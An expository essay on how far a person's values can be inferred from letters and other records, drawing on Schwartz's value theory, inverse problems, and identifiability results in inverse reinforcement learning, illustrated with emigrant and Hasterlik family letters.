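# How Much of a Person's Values Can Be Recovered from a Limited Written Record

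## The question and the terms needed to state it

A person's *record* is the surviving text of what they wrote or said, such as letters, diaries, posts and transcripts. Biographers, historians, psychologists and builders of AI systems read records to learn what people valued. How much they can learn depends on how a person's values affected what they wrote or said, and on what happened to the text afterwards.

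Suppose a young man emigrates and writes home every month for six years. He asks after his mother's cough, encloses money, remembers birthdays and apologises when a letter is late. He might do all this because he loves his family, or because he wants to keep their approval. These motives would lead him to act differently if he had to send the money anonymously, or if helping a sister meant defying their father. Nothing of the kind comes up in the six years, so the letters fit both motives equally well, and a descendant could not tell from them which one he had.

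### Values, preferences and dispositions

A *value* is a lasting goal or standard that a person ranks against others and that guides choices across situations. This definition condenses one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) lists six features of values that most theorists accept: values are beliefs tied to feeling; they refer to desirable goals; they apply beyond particular actions and situations; they serve as standards for judging people and events; people order them by importance; and the relative importance of the values at stake guides what people do. The ordering matters most to a reader of letters, because nearly everyone cares about family and about being well thought of. The two letter writers differ only in which they put first when the two conflict.

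A *preference* ranks particular options, such as sending ten dollars home over spending it. Different values can produce the same preference. Schwartz gives the example of a survey that asks people to choose the most important goal for their country. Someone who picks freedom of speech presumably values openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might pick it too. In Israeli data, the people who most wanted citizens to have more say in government were, surprisingly, those who prized conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz suspects this was because the government at the time was pursuing policies they detested.

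A *disposition* is what a person would do or say in a given situation, whether or not it ever arises. The emigrant either has or lacks a disposition to help his sister against his father's wishes, even if she never asks. Values influence dispositions but don't fully determine them, because ability, habit and nerve also matter. Schwartz makes a related point about traits in *Basic Human Values*, that people who value creativity are not always creative and people who conform do not always value conformity. We can therefore correctly predict what somebody would have written and still be wrong about what they valued.

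### Schwartz's ten values and how to measure them

Much of the research on values and text uses Schwartz's categories. He identified ten basic values, each defined by the goal it expresses, and argued that people in all cultures recognise them.

| Value | Central goal | A person who holds it, as the questionnaire portrays them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Makes their own decisions |
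| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Looks for adventure and takes risks |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Seeks every chance of fun |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Wants admiration for what they do |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wants to be rich |
| Security | Safety and stability | Avoids anything dangerous |
| Conformity | Restraint of whatever would upset others or break norms | Avoids anything people would call wrong |
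| Tradition | Commitment to inherited customs | Follows family or religious custom |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Wants to care for those around them |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Wants equal treatment for everyone |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Values close together on it have similar motives, so one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, tend to conflict. Benevolence and conformity are close together because both promote cooperative and supportive relations, but Schwartz notes that people act on benevolence from an inner motive and on conformity to avoid bad consequences for themselves. The two letter writers differ in nearly the same way, although a son who wants applause as well as acceptance would also score on achievement. Affectionate letters would probably make it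 fairly easy to distinguish benevolence from power, but hard to distinguish it from conformity.

Schwartz (2012) reports that his theory had already led to hundreds of studies, and in the same year he and his colleagues divided the ten values into nineteen narrower ones. Researchers have also looked for these values in text. *Whose Values?* (2025) lists work on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays, book chapters and Reddit posts. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) studies language models as readers. It treats telling expressed values apart as a prerequisite for interpreting anyone's profile, and describes mistakes by how far apart the confused values are on the circle.

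Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the values directly. Each portrait describes a person in a sentence or two without mentioning values, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. The European Social Survey, which polls people across Europe every two years, has carried a version with 21 portraits since 2002. In the scoring that the German social-science institute GESIS documents, a person's score for a value is the average of their answers to its portraits, with three portraits for universalism and two for every other value.

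The analyst then turns these scores into priorities by subtracting each person's average across all 21 answers, because some people say "very much like me" to almost everything. For example, a woman might average 5.2 overall and 5.5 on benevolence, while a man averages 3.5 overall and 4.5 on benevolence. Her raw benevolence score is higher, but her centred score is 0.3 and his is 1.0, so benevolence ranks higher among his values than among hers. Any method that infers values from text has to recover this relative ranking, which can't be determined from warm language alone.

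Researchers can use the questionnaire as a *criterion*, an independent measure for checking what they infer about a person's values from a written record. The answers are still self-reported, and Schwartz concedes that they might be lip service, but replies that the scores correlate with behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation.

### From values to text, and back

A *forward model* describes how a writer's values (*v*), beliefs (*b*), situation (*s*) and audience (*a*) produce a text (*t*). It can be written as *t = F(v, b, s, a) + e*, where *e* is everything accidental, such as haste or a bad mood.

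Each input can change the text while the values stay the same. If the emigrant comes to believe that his father spends the money on drink, he may stop enclosing it but still love his family as much as before. Situations also make some values hard to express. Schwartz gives the example of universalism for people with strongly ethnocentric friends.

Audience can matter just as much. In *A Family Dispersed*, the historian Suzanne Sinke (2015) studied the letters of the Hasterliks, a Viennese family with Jewish roots who scattered around the time Germany annexed Austria in 1938. In July 1939 a streetcar knocked down Paul Hasterlik, a retired doctor in his seventies. He wrote to his daughter Gusti in New York, but mentioned the accident only after four paragraphs about birthday greetings, friends and piano playing. He said he had needed little more than a tape bandage and a few headache pills.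 His other daughter, Mia, wrote to Gusti behind his back, describing a gashed forehead and several broken ribs and warning that "Papi's reports are always so very rosy." A reader whose forward model leaves out the audience would take Paul for a man who made light of injury, but once the model includes Gusti, his calm looks like concern for her.

Inferring values from text is an *inverse problem*. Siltanen (2014), in *General theory of inverse problems*, describes such a problem as interpreting an indirect measurement, where one wants to know *x* but can measure only something that depends on *x*. Here the reader wants to know the values *v*, has the text *t*, and usually has to guess at the writer's beliefs, situation and audience.

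Inferring people's values from their letters takes a lot of guessing. In *The Letters They Sent Home*, Helbich found that nineteenth-century German emigrants who mentioned American equality almost all praised it. They wrote that nobody had to doff his hat and that the farmer ate at the same table as his servants. Perhaps they valued equality, but Helbich also allows that they embellished, that American ideology had influenced them, and that they dwelt on the subject because they expected people in Germany to be interested.

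A reader who has only a finished text also cannot ask the writer follow-up questions. Schnell (2026) discusses whether anyone can tell AI-written prose from human prose in the essay *Who Wrote This?*, and calls the task "reconstruction rather than interrogation". The same is true of inferring a writer's values from a text.

### What it means for text to fix a value

*P(v)* is the pattern of text that a person with values *v* would produce under a given forward model, meaning every possible letter and its probability. Unlimited text from that person would reveal *P(v)* exactly, but nothing more. A value is *identifiable* if no other value gives the same pattern, so unlimited text of that kind would single it out. Values that share a pattern form an *equivalence class*. If the class has several members but excludes some candidates, the value is *partially identifiable*, because unlimited text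 would rule out some candidates but still leave more than one. The emigrant's letters rule out a man who dislikes his family and has nothing to gain from them. They fit both the loving son and the approval-seeking son, and perhaps a third who hopes to inherit the farm.

Identifiability always depends on the forward model and the kind of data. Letters home may never be enough to tell the first two sons apart, while a private diary might be. For some kinds of data and some models, mathematicians have proved that no amount of evidence can remove the ambiguity.

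A reader needs something from outside the record to choose within an equivalence class. A *prior* is what the reader assumes about a person before opening the record, usually from knowledge of people in general. For instance, the 2012 round of the European Social Survey covered 54,673 people in 29 countries. GESIS reports that, on the scale from 1 to 6, they gave an average of 4.84 to the portrait of someone who wants to help those around them and 3.94 to the portrait of someone who thinks people should always follow rules. A reader who knew nothing else about a present-day European could start from those figures, but they would be a poor guide to the values of a Saxon farmhand in 1850.

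Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how a prior combines with a record:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the letters if he loves them ÷ probability of the letters if he wants approval)

When two values belong to the same equivalence class, the fraction in brackets is exactly 1, so a descendant who begins by thinking love is three times as likely as approval will still think so after reading a thousand letters, and her conclusion will rest entirely on what she believed before reading them.

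Priors matter even when the text carries evidence. Schnell gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of human essays and 95 percent of AI essays. If 1 percent of all essays come from AI, a flagged essay has about a 16 percent chance of being one of them. If half do, the chance with the same detector is 95 percent.

### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard described a well-posed problem as one that is "possible and determined". Mathematicians now read this as three conditions. *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (Latz, 2019) lists them: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data, so that a small change in the data changes the solution only slightly. The problem of recovering a person's values from a written record can fail each of these conditions.

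Existence fails when no value, run through the forward model, would produce the record. For example, a man might preach thrift to his brother in March and boast in May of what he lost at cards. If the model gives him one fixed ranking of values and has him write sincerely, no ranking would produce both letters. The fault then lies with the model, and the usual repair is to allow for noise, the *e* in the formula. But Latz shows that if the noise can take any form and there are at least two candidates, the problem is ill-posed, because some error would reconcile each candidate with the data. A reader who can dismiss any inconsistent letter as noise can therefore attribute any values to the writer.

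Uniqueness fails for the two sons.

A reading lacks stability when it depends on only a page or two. In February 1939 Mia sent two letters in one envelope to her thirteen-year-old daughter Giulia, whom she had just taken to safety in Switzerland. The first is a string of orders (be modest, do your homework, obey me) with up to six exclamation marks each. In the second, written slightly later, Mia is relieved that Giulia is happy, jokes about a porter who sounded like a comedian, and ends with hugs and kisses. Mia would look like a mother who prized obedience above most things if only the first letter had survived, and like an indulgent one if only the second had.

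The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to every candidate instead of choosing one. Latz proves that for large classes of problems these probabilities exist, are unique and change only slightly when the data change slightly. This makes the approach more disciplined, but an answer with all three properties may still be three to one, the same odds the reader started with.

### Three reasons for failure

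Sometimes no amount of such text would reveal the value, because the candidates are in the same equivalence class. The reader then needs a different kind of evidence, or an assumption strong enough to decide between them and stated openly enough for others to dispute. If the writer is alive, the obvious course is to ask. Schnell points out that an examiner can choose questions that two candidates would answer differently, whereas the reader of a finished essay has only the evidence it happens to contain.

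In other cases the candidates would write differently, but there is too little text for the difference to show. If the emigrant's family has a serious quarrel once in ten years, six years of letters may well not cover one. More letters of the same kind do help here, and a reader can calculate roughly how many are needed. But it is hard to tell this shortage from true ambiguity by looking at the data. *Bayesian inference for inverse problems* gives an example in which three different signals become practically indistinguishable after blurring. A reader needs the forward model to judge whether another hundred letters would be worth finding.

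The surviving text may also be a biased selection. Writers leave things out, as Paul did, and then people decide what to keep. When Mia cleared her Vienna apartment, she had to choose what to burn and what to ship, and she agonised over the letters, among other things. Archives add a further filter. Helbich estimates that about 280 million letters went from the United States to Germany between 1820 and 1914, some 100 million of them private. The collection he worked with held 5,000, or at best one private letter in 20,000. Families had to have kept those letters and then answered a public appeal for them, and there is no reason to think that bitter or shameful letters were as likely to be included. Adding letters that passed through the same filter makes matters worse, because the reader grows more confident of a slanted picture. It helps to know how the filter worked, or to find text that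 escaped it, as Mia's letter about the accident escaped her father.

Knowledge of the filter can come from the writer's own family. In January 1940 Paul wrote from Vienna that a musician friend was still sick and that he could not visit because of the danger of infection. Sinke reports that Paul's granddaughter Giulia, who translated the letter after the war, took "sick" to mean that the Nazis were holding the friend and "infection" to mean the risk that Paul would be labelled Jewish himself. She could read it this way because she knew the people and the circumstances.

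## What choices leave undetermined when the writer's reasoning is known

An emigrant might write home that he stayed at the mill another winter, turned down a cousin's offer of work in Ohio and put forty dollars in the bank. Biographers routinely infer from such choices what the man wanted, and computer scientists study a formal version of this problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores how good each outcome or action is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) relate it to the economists' idea of revealed preference, and write mainly for readers who want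 to learn a person's true preferences and intentions.

The mathematical model represents a life as a series of situations. In each one the person picks an action, which leads to each possible next situation with some probability. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future. The *planner* is the process that turns the reward function into a *policy*, a complete list of the person's dispositions that specifies what they would do in every situation, or how likely they would be to take each action.

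A reader who has unlimited true reports of a writer's choices, and who knows his planner and what he believed about the odds, can work out his policy for every situation he keeps meeting. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first formalized the problem of inferring rewards from behavior, and found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The set always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, because all actions are equally good to a person who cares about nothing.

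Part of the difficulty is that a reward function has more unknowns than a policy. With ten situations and three actions in each, a reward function contains thirty numbers, while a policy contains only twenty free ones, since the three probabilities in each situation must add up to one. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of this research and a parallel literature in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that a noisy chooser's behaviour fixes only how much better one action is than another in the same situation, which leaves the overall level in each of the ten situations undetermined.

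### Constants and scale

A cheerful man and a gloomy one might differ only in that every outcome is worth five points more to the cheerful one, and they would make the same choices. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also doesn't change what an optimal chooser does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves both points for tasks that never end. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same rewards after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.

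The constant added to each reward matters when people can choose how long something lasts, an exception that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes. An apprentice who loses 1 for each day of training will finish as fast as he can. If each day were worth 2 more, he would gain 1 a day and might prolong his training.

Scale needs more care once people choose inconsistently. A common model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

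P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

where u(A) and u(B) are the rewards and *b* measures consistency. At *b* = 0 the person might as well toss a coin, and at a high *b* they almost always take the better option. Suppose a woman's letters cover a great many free Sundays, and she went to church on 88 percent of them and for a walk on the rest. If church is worth 1 more to her than a walk and her *b* is 2, then *b* times the gap is 2 and the formula gives 0.88. If church is worth 2 more and her *b* is 1, the product is again 2 and the formula again gives 0.88. She may care mildly about church and be steady in her habits, or care twice as much and be more easily distracted. No number of Sundays can separate strength of preference from consistency, because only the product affects what she does.

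A reader who knew *b* could work out the gap, but *b* is part of the planner, and few readers know a writer's planner that precisely. Without *b*, a reader can still compare gaps within one person. Suppose the same woman chose sewing over reading 73 percent of the time, and was as consistent in that choice as in the one between church and a walk. The product of *b* and the gap is 1 for sewing and reading, so the gap between church and a walk is twice as large. Such comparisons can help rank her values against each other, which the definition of a value requires. They can't establish that she cared more about church than her brother did, unless the reader assumes that the two were equally consistent.

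### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity concerns the point at which the reward arrives. Take a mill worker who can spend his wages or save them. Once he has savings, he can buy a farm or sail home. Two reward functions for him might look like this:

| Action | Reward if he wants land | Reward if he enjoys saving |
|---|---|---|
| Spends his wages | 1 | 1 |
| Saves his wages | −2 | 4 |
| Buys a farm with his savings | 10 | 4 |
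| Sails home with his savings | 7 | 1 |

Under both functions, saving and then buying the farm totals 8, saving and then sailing home 5, and spending 1. Once he has the savings, the farm is still worth 3 more than the voyage, so he saves and buys the farm whichever function is his. We therefore can't tell from his choices whether he puts up with thrift for the sake of land or enjoys saving as much as he enjoys the farm.

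Computer scientists call this kind of change *potential shaping*. It turns a reward function R₁ into another, R₂, by the formula

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where *s* is the situation before the action *a*, *s′* is the situation after it, and *γ* is the discount factor. The potential *Φ* assigns a number to each situation and can take any values, except that it is zero once everything is over. In the table, *Φ* is 6 for having savings and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is 1. The change works like a loan: the man receives 6 extra when he acquires savings and pays back 6 when he uses them. Over any course of events all these loans cancel except the one for the situation he starts in. That leaves every option open to him lower by the same amount, *Φ(s)*, so the best option is still the best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* prove this by working backwards from the last step, and trace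 a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Because the gaps between options don't change, a noisy chooser would also make the same mistakes equally often.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the only other changes that preserve optimal behaviour in every environment are positive scaling and, where it is harmless, adding a constant. Better statistics can't remove the ambiguity, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes as a fact about the model, "not a quirk of any particular estimator".

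The two reward functions can still lead to different behaviour if circumstances change. Suppose the banks become so unsafe that three savers in four lose everything. For the man who wants land, saving is now worth −2 plus a quarter of 10, or 0.5, so he spends his wages instead. The man who enjoys the act of saving still gets 4, plus a quarter of 4, so he keeps saving. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that reward functions which fit the observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences. But if the second man instead enjoys having savings, a bank failure takes that pleasure away as well. The formula then gives him −2 when the bank fails, so his expected total is also 0.5, and he behaves like the man who wants land in these circumstances and in any others.

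Economists often deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in each situation in advance, such as setting the value of doing nothing at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but yields false rewards. A biographer who takes for granted that nobody enjoys thrift makes the same kind of assumption, and will conclude that the mill worker longed for land. Rawat and Rust also show that a perfect fit proves little, because a model that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it reproduces any pattern of noisy choice exactly. Under that model, the mill worker values each thing he does for its own sake, and values it more the more often he does it.

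### Outcomes the person never faced

Choices also reveal little about outcomes that never came up. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that how little depends on how the person chooses. A noisy chooser eventually tries every available action, so in the long run only the rewards of outcomes he can't reach stay completely undetermined. An optimal chooser also never visits situations that he could reach but has no reason to. If he could have gone to California and never did, the reader learns that California wasn't attractive enough to justify the journey, but not whether he disliked the idea or nearly went. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for noisy choosers to infinitely many situations and actions. Behaviour still can't distinguish between rewards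 that differ only by potential shaping or in events that have no chance of happening.

A quarrel with his father over a sister would show whether a son acted from love or from a desire for approval. But if the father died before the son emigrated, or there was no sister, no such quarrel could appear in the son's letters, however many he wrote, and nothing he did could show how he would have chosen in one.

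### When the ambiguity does no harm

A reader may not need to know which member of an equivalence class is the true one. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for this. They treat a source of data as a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns the data a person with those rewards would produce. The intended use is another function, *g*, which takes a reward function and returns the answer the reader wants. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when

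f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions, so that every member of a class gives the same answer.

Both reward functions in the table make the same prediction about whether the mill worker will save next year if the banks stay as sound as before, so a reader who wants only that prediction needn't choose between them. She would have to choose if she wanted to predict what he would do after a run on the banks. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The engineers needed good routes on much the same roads, so they didn't need to know why people avoid hills. A biographer wants the reward function itself, so any ambiguity that affects the order of a person's values will affect her answer.

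The condition also lets us compare sources. One source is strictly more informative than another if its classes subdivide the other's. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can separate some candidates that the other can't. But they find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. A man's account book may therefore add less to his letters than one would hope, since both record the same choices in the same circumstances.

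They also prove a result about carrying a reward function over to new circumstances. Suppose a clerk keeps applying for posts that he has an even chance of getting. Success might be worth 10 to him and failure −4, an average of 3. Or he might take pride in trying, and get 3 either way. His applications look the same in both cases, but if his chances fall to one in ten, an application is worth an average of −2.6 on the first account and still 3 on the second. Their theorem covers rewards that depend on how an action turns out. If a method can't tell such accounts apart, the average rewards it infers could be anything at all wherever the odds have changed. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* examines how much worse the results are in practical use when the method picks the wrong reward function from a set it can't tell apart.

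### What comparisons leave out

Writers also compare their experiences, as when a sailor writes that the week in port was better than the week of storms. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) studies comparisons of this kind, in which people see two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train AI systems. The usual model assumes that people favour the stretch with the greater total reward. The paper proves that under this model even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the best behaviour.

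Comparisons between periods of equal length still leave a constant undetermined. Adding the same amount to the value of every week of the voyage does not change how much better the week in port was than the week of storms. But it may change whether the sailor would sign on for another year or leave at the next harbour. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a simple task in which an agent loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. If each step earns 1 instead, every comparison between stretches of equal length comes out the same, but the best behaviour is now to avoid the goal.

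Choices can also leave the discount factor undetermined. When each comparison covers only a single step, future rewards don't affect the answer, so someone who lives for the moment and someone who plans decades ahead could give identical answers. A diary that only compares one day with another has the same limitation.

Comparisons can also leave attitudes to risk open. Suppose a writer can choose a safe outcome worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss, where the loss is worth −10. If the win is worth 11 to him, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and he should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and he should refuse. Either way he ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so if he is consistent and says only which outcomes he prefers, his comparisons don't show whether he would gamble. Inconsistency would help, because a noisy judge misorders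 two outcomes more often the closer they are in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones if the noise follows the formula above with a known *b*.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a decision by *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best available choice. They proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the best behaviour, even when the discount factor is unknown. The regret model also predicted the preferences of human volunteers better than a model based on total reward. For someone reading letters, "I was right to sell, although the price went up afterwards" may therefore reveal more about the writer's values than any number of remarks about which year turned out well.

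### A diarist who resolves to stop drinking

Most of this research assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate. Much psychological evidence suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + *t*). Their preferences can then reverse as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with someone who buys a gym membership and never exercises. Hyperbolic discounting also fits a diarist who keeps resolving to stop drinking.

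A man divides the value of each outcome by one plus the number of days until it happens. To him, pouring away his whisky on Sunday is worth −1, going without a drink on Monday is worth −16, and having a clear head on Tuesday is worth 30. Doing nothing on Sunday and drinking on Monday are each worth 0. On Sunday, the plan to stay sober is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he pours the whisky away and writes down his resolution. On Monday, staying sober is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he buys another bottle.

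What the diarist does depends on how he deals with the reversal. Skalse and Abate call a person *resolute* if he sticks to his original plan, *naïve* if he makes a new plan at each step without foreseeing that he will abandon it, and *sophisticated* if he foresees this and acts accordingly. A resolute diarist stays sober. A sophisticated one doesn't pour the whisky away, because he foresees that he would go back to drinking. If he makes a resolution every Sunday and breaks it every Monday, that suggests he is naïve. Even if the reader knows that he is naïve and knows exactly how he discounts the future, she can't tell whether he would be better off sober by his own standards.

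For instance, he might get nothing from a clear head, mind a dry evening only slightly (−1), and enjoy making a resolution (+1). On Sunday the resolution is worth 1, and on Monday staying sober is worth −1, as before, so he behaves the same way and lapses just as often. But if each man gave all three days equal weight, the one who values a clear head would stay sober, at a total of 13, while the one who enjoys resolutions would make one and then drink. His choices can't separate the two, though his remorse on Tuesday might if he writes sincerely.

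Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In nearly every environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under constant-rate discounting. The proof requires only that the two kinds of discounting weight the next step differently. Readers who ask what a wavering person "really" wanted often mean what he would have chosen without the wavering, and they can't learn that from more years of the same diary.

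### Watching the same person in other circumstances

Amin and Singh reply that much of this ambiguity comes from watching someone in only one environment. They accept that added constants and positive scaling can never be determined, but regard these as a matter of units. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability* and show that an observer who can change the environment can remove it.

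In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or a square y on the way is mildly rewarding too. The observer moves some walls and sees that y attracts the agent. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y instead, which helps show how much each is worth.

If the observer can arrange the environment freely, she needs few experiments. She first offers the agent many choices at once, each between two outcomes, and keeps the outcomes it picks. Each round halves the candidates for the best outcome, and she finds the worst in a similar way. She then offers each remaining outcome against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until she finds the point where the agent switches. For 1,000 outcomes and a precision of one part in a hundred, this takes fewer than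 thirty experiments.

Amin and Singh concede that such power is unrealistic, so they also ran simulations in which the observer could only build walls. Each maze had a hundred squares, with one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an average worst error above 5.

A reader with a finished record can't do any of this. The writer has already lived through the environments it covers, and the reader can't give him a safer bank or a quarrel with his father. The method also assumes that the observer sees what the agent would do in every situation, but a record shows at most what the writer did in the situations he met. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up by Amin, Singh and a colleague, adds that the ambiguity remains even when the person actively helps the observer, if both stay in a single environment.

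Some people, such as emigrants, live in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments can determine their rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Letters from before and after a bank panic might therefore show whether the mill worker wants land or enjoys saving. But the proof requires the person's rewards to be the same in both environments. Helbich suspected that American ideology had influenced what German emigrants wrote about equality. If it also changed what they valued, their letters from before and after they emigrated reflect two reward functions, each observed in only one environment.

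## What stays undetermined when the writer may be irrational or insincere

A biographer seldom knows how her subject made his decisions. He may have been impulsive or a poor judge of risk, and he may have flattered the people he wrote to. She then has to infer both his reward function (what he valued) and his planner (how he acted on those values) from behaviour that shows only their joint effect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

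### Any wish can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function, written *p(R) = π*, where *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and *π* the policy. They assume that the observer knows a person's entire policy. She can already predict what he would do in any situation, so watching him for longer would teach her nothing. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with him if together they yield his policy, and she has to choose among the compatible pairs.

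Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof pairs each reward function with a planner that returns the person's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. So an emigrant who sends money home each month might want his family to starve, if his planner makes him send the money regardless. His behavior is consistent with this explanation, even though nobody would believe it.

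Three pairs fit any policy at all:

| Planner | What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | Follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| Greedy | To do exactly what he does: those actions are worth 1 and all others 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly what he does: those actions are worth −1 and all others 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

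Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*. Each one describes what the man does but not why. Observing him in new circumstances doesn't help identify his values, although it can when the observer knows the planner. His policy already specifies what he would do after a bank failure or a quarrel with his father, and all three pairs fit that behavior.

The theorem matters most to someone who wants to act on the man's wishes. Suppose a nephew manages a farm for an uncle who has disappeared. Selling the farm is worth 1 to the uncle and keeping it −1, or the other way round, and the nephew doesn't know which. The wrong choice leaves the uncle 2 short of the best result. If the nephew hedges by selling half the land, the result is worth 0 either way, which is 1 short. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever course an assistant follows, some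 reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. This bound describes a worst case, so the nephew may do better, but he can't be sure of that unless he assumes something about his uncle.

### Why simpler explanations are no better

The obvious response is to apply Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

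Suppose the shortest program that lists everything the emigrant would do has 10,000 characters. A program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter, because adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, would make it produce the list. Each degenerate pair needs only the 10,000 characters and a brief instruction that presents the list as a planner or as a reward function. The three degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of his behaviour can be.

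An account of a man's values and biases that most people would accept is probably longer than the shortest one that fits his behavior. It might be that he loves his family, worries about money and underestimates how long everything takes. Writing this as a program requires specifying how badly he underestimates, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that reasonable accounts are longer as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable account.

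Simplicity also fails to distinguish an account from its exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the emigrant, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that pursues the negative of whatever it receives, because the two minus signs cancel. A difference of a few characters in length could still matter. A common way of turning length into probability halves the probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make an account about a thousand times less probable. But there is no reason to expect the true account to be the shorter one, because a program can store a man's aversions and minimise them in about the same space as it stores his wishes and maximises them.

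Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner is still among the simplest when running time counts toward complexity, because it only has to look up the list. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair that treats the man as indifferent in half of his situations and greedy in the rest.

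Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account of the emigrant is a single character and every other account is enormously long. Lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and it is an open question which languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. A language with short names for ordinary human motives would favour the sensible account, but its designer would have to decide in advance which motives are ordinary.

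They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that she can't derive from observation.

### Whether a writer's own words escape the theorem

The emigrant can also explain himself. If he writes "I send the money because I love you all", a reader may think that this answers the question. The theorem still applies, for four reasons:

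1. Writing a sentence is an action. The son chose this sentence over others and over silence, and he knew that his mother would read it.
2. A policy covers every action, so it already includes everything he would write, to anyone, in any situation.
3. The sentence is evidence of love only if the reader assumes something about how he comes to write such sentences. She might assume *sincerity*, that he writes what he believes about himself, and *self-knowledge*, that what he believes about himself is true.
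4. He can't supply these assumptions by writing more. An insincere man would also write "I mean this from the heart".

Even unlimited text therefore leaves his values open until the reader adds an assumption of her own.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because most people who lied to their mother, their friends and their diary for thirty years would slip. But this objection relies on a claim about planners, namely that lying takes effort and few people bother when nobody is reading. This is a much milder assumption than that every letter is true, and most readers would grant it. So the argument shows only that the reader relies on assumptions about the writer, which she can state and defend, not that text is poor evidence.

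Three sons could write the same sentence about love and money:

| Son | What moves him | What he thinks moves him | What he writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Love | Love | Love |
| Flattering | Approval | Approval | Love |
| Self-deceived | Approval | Love | Love |

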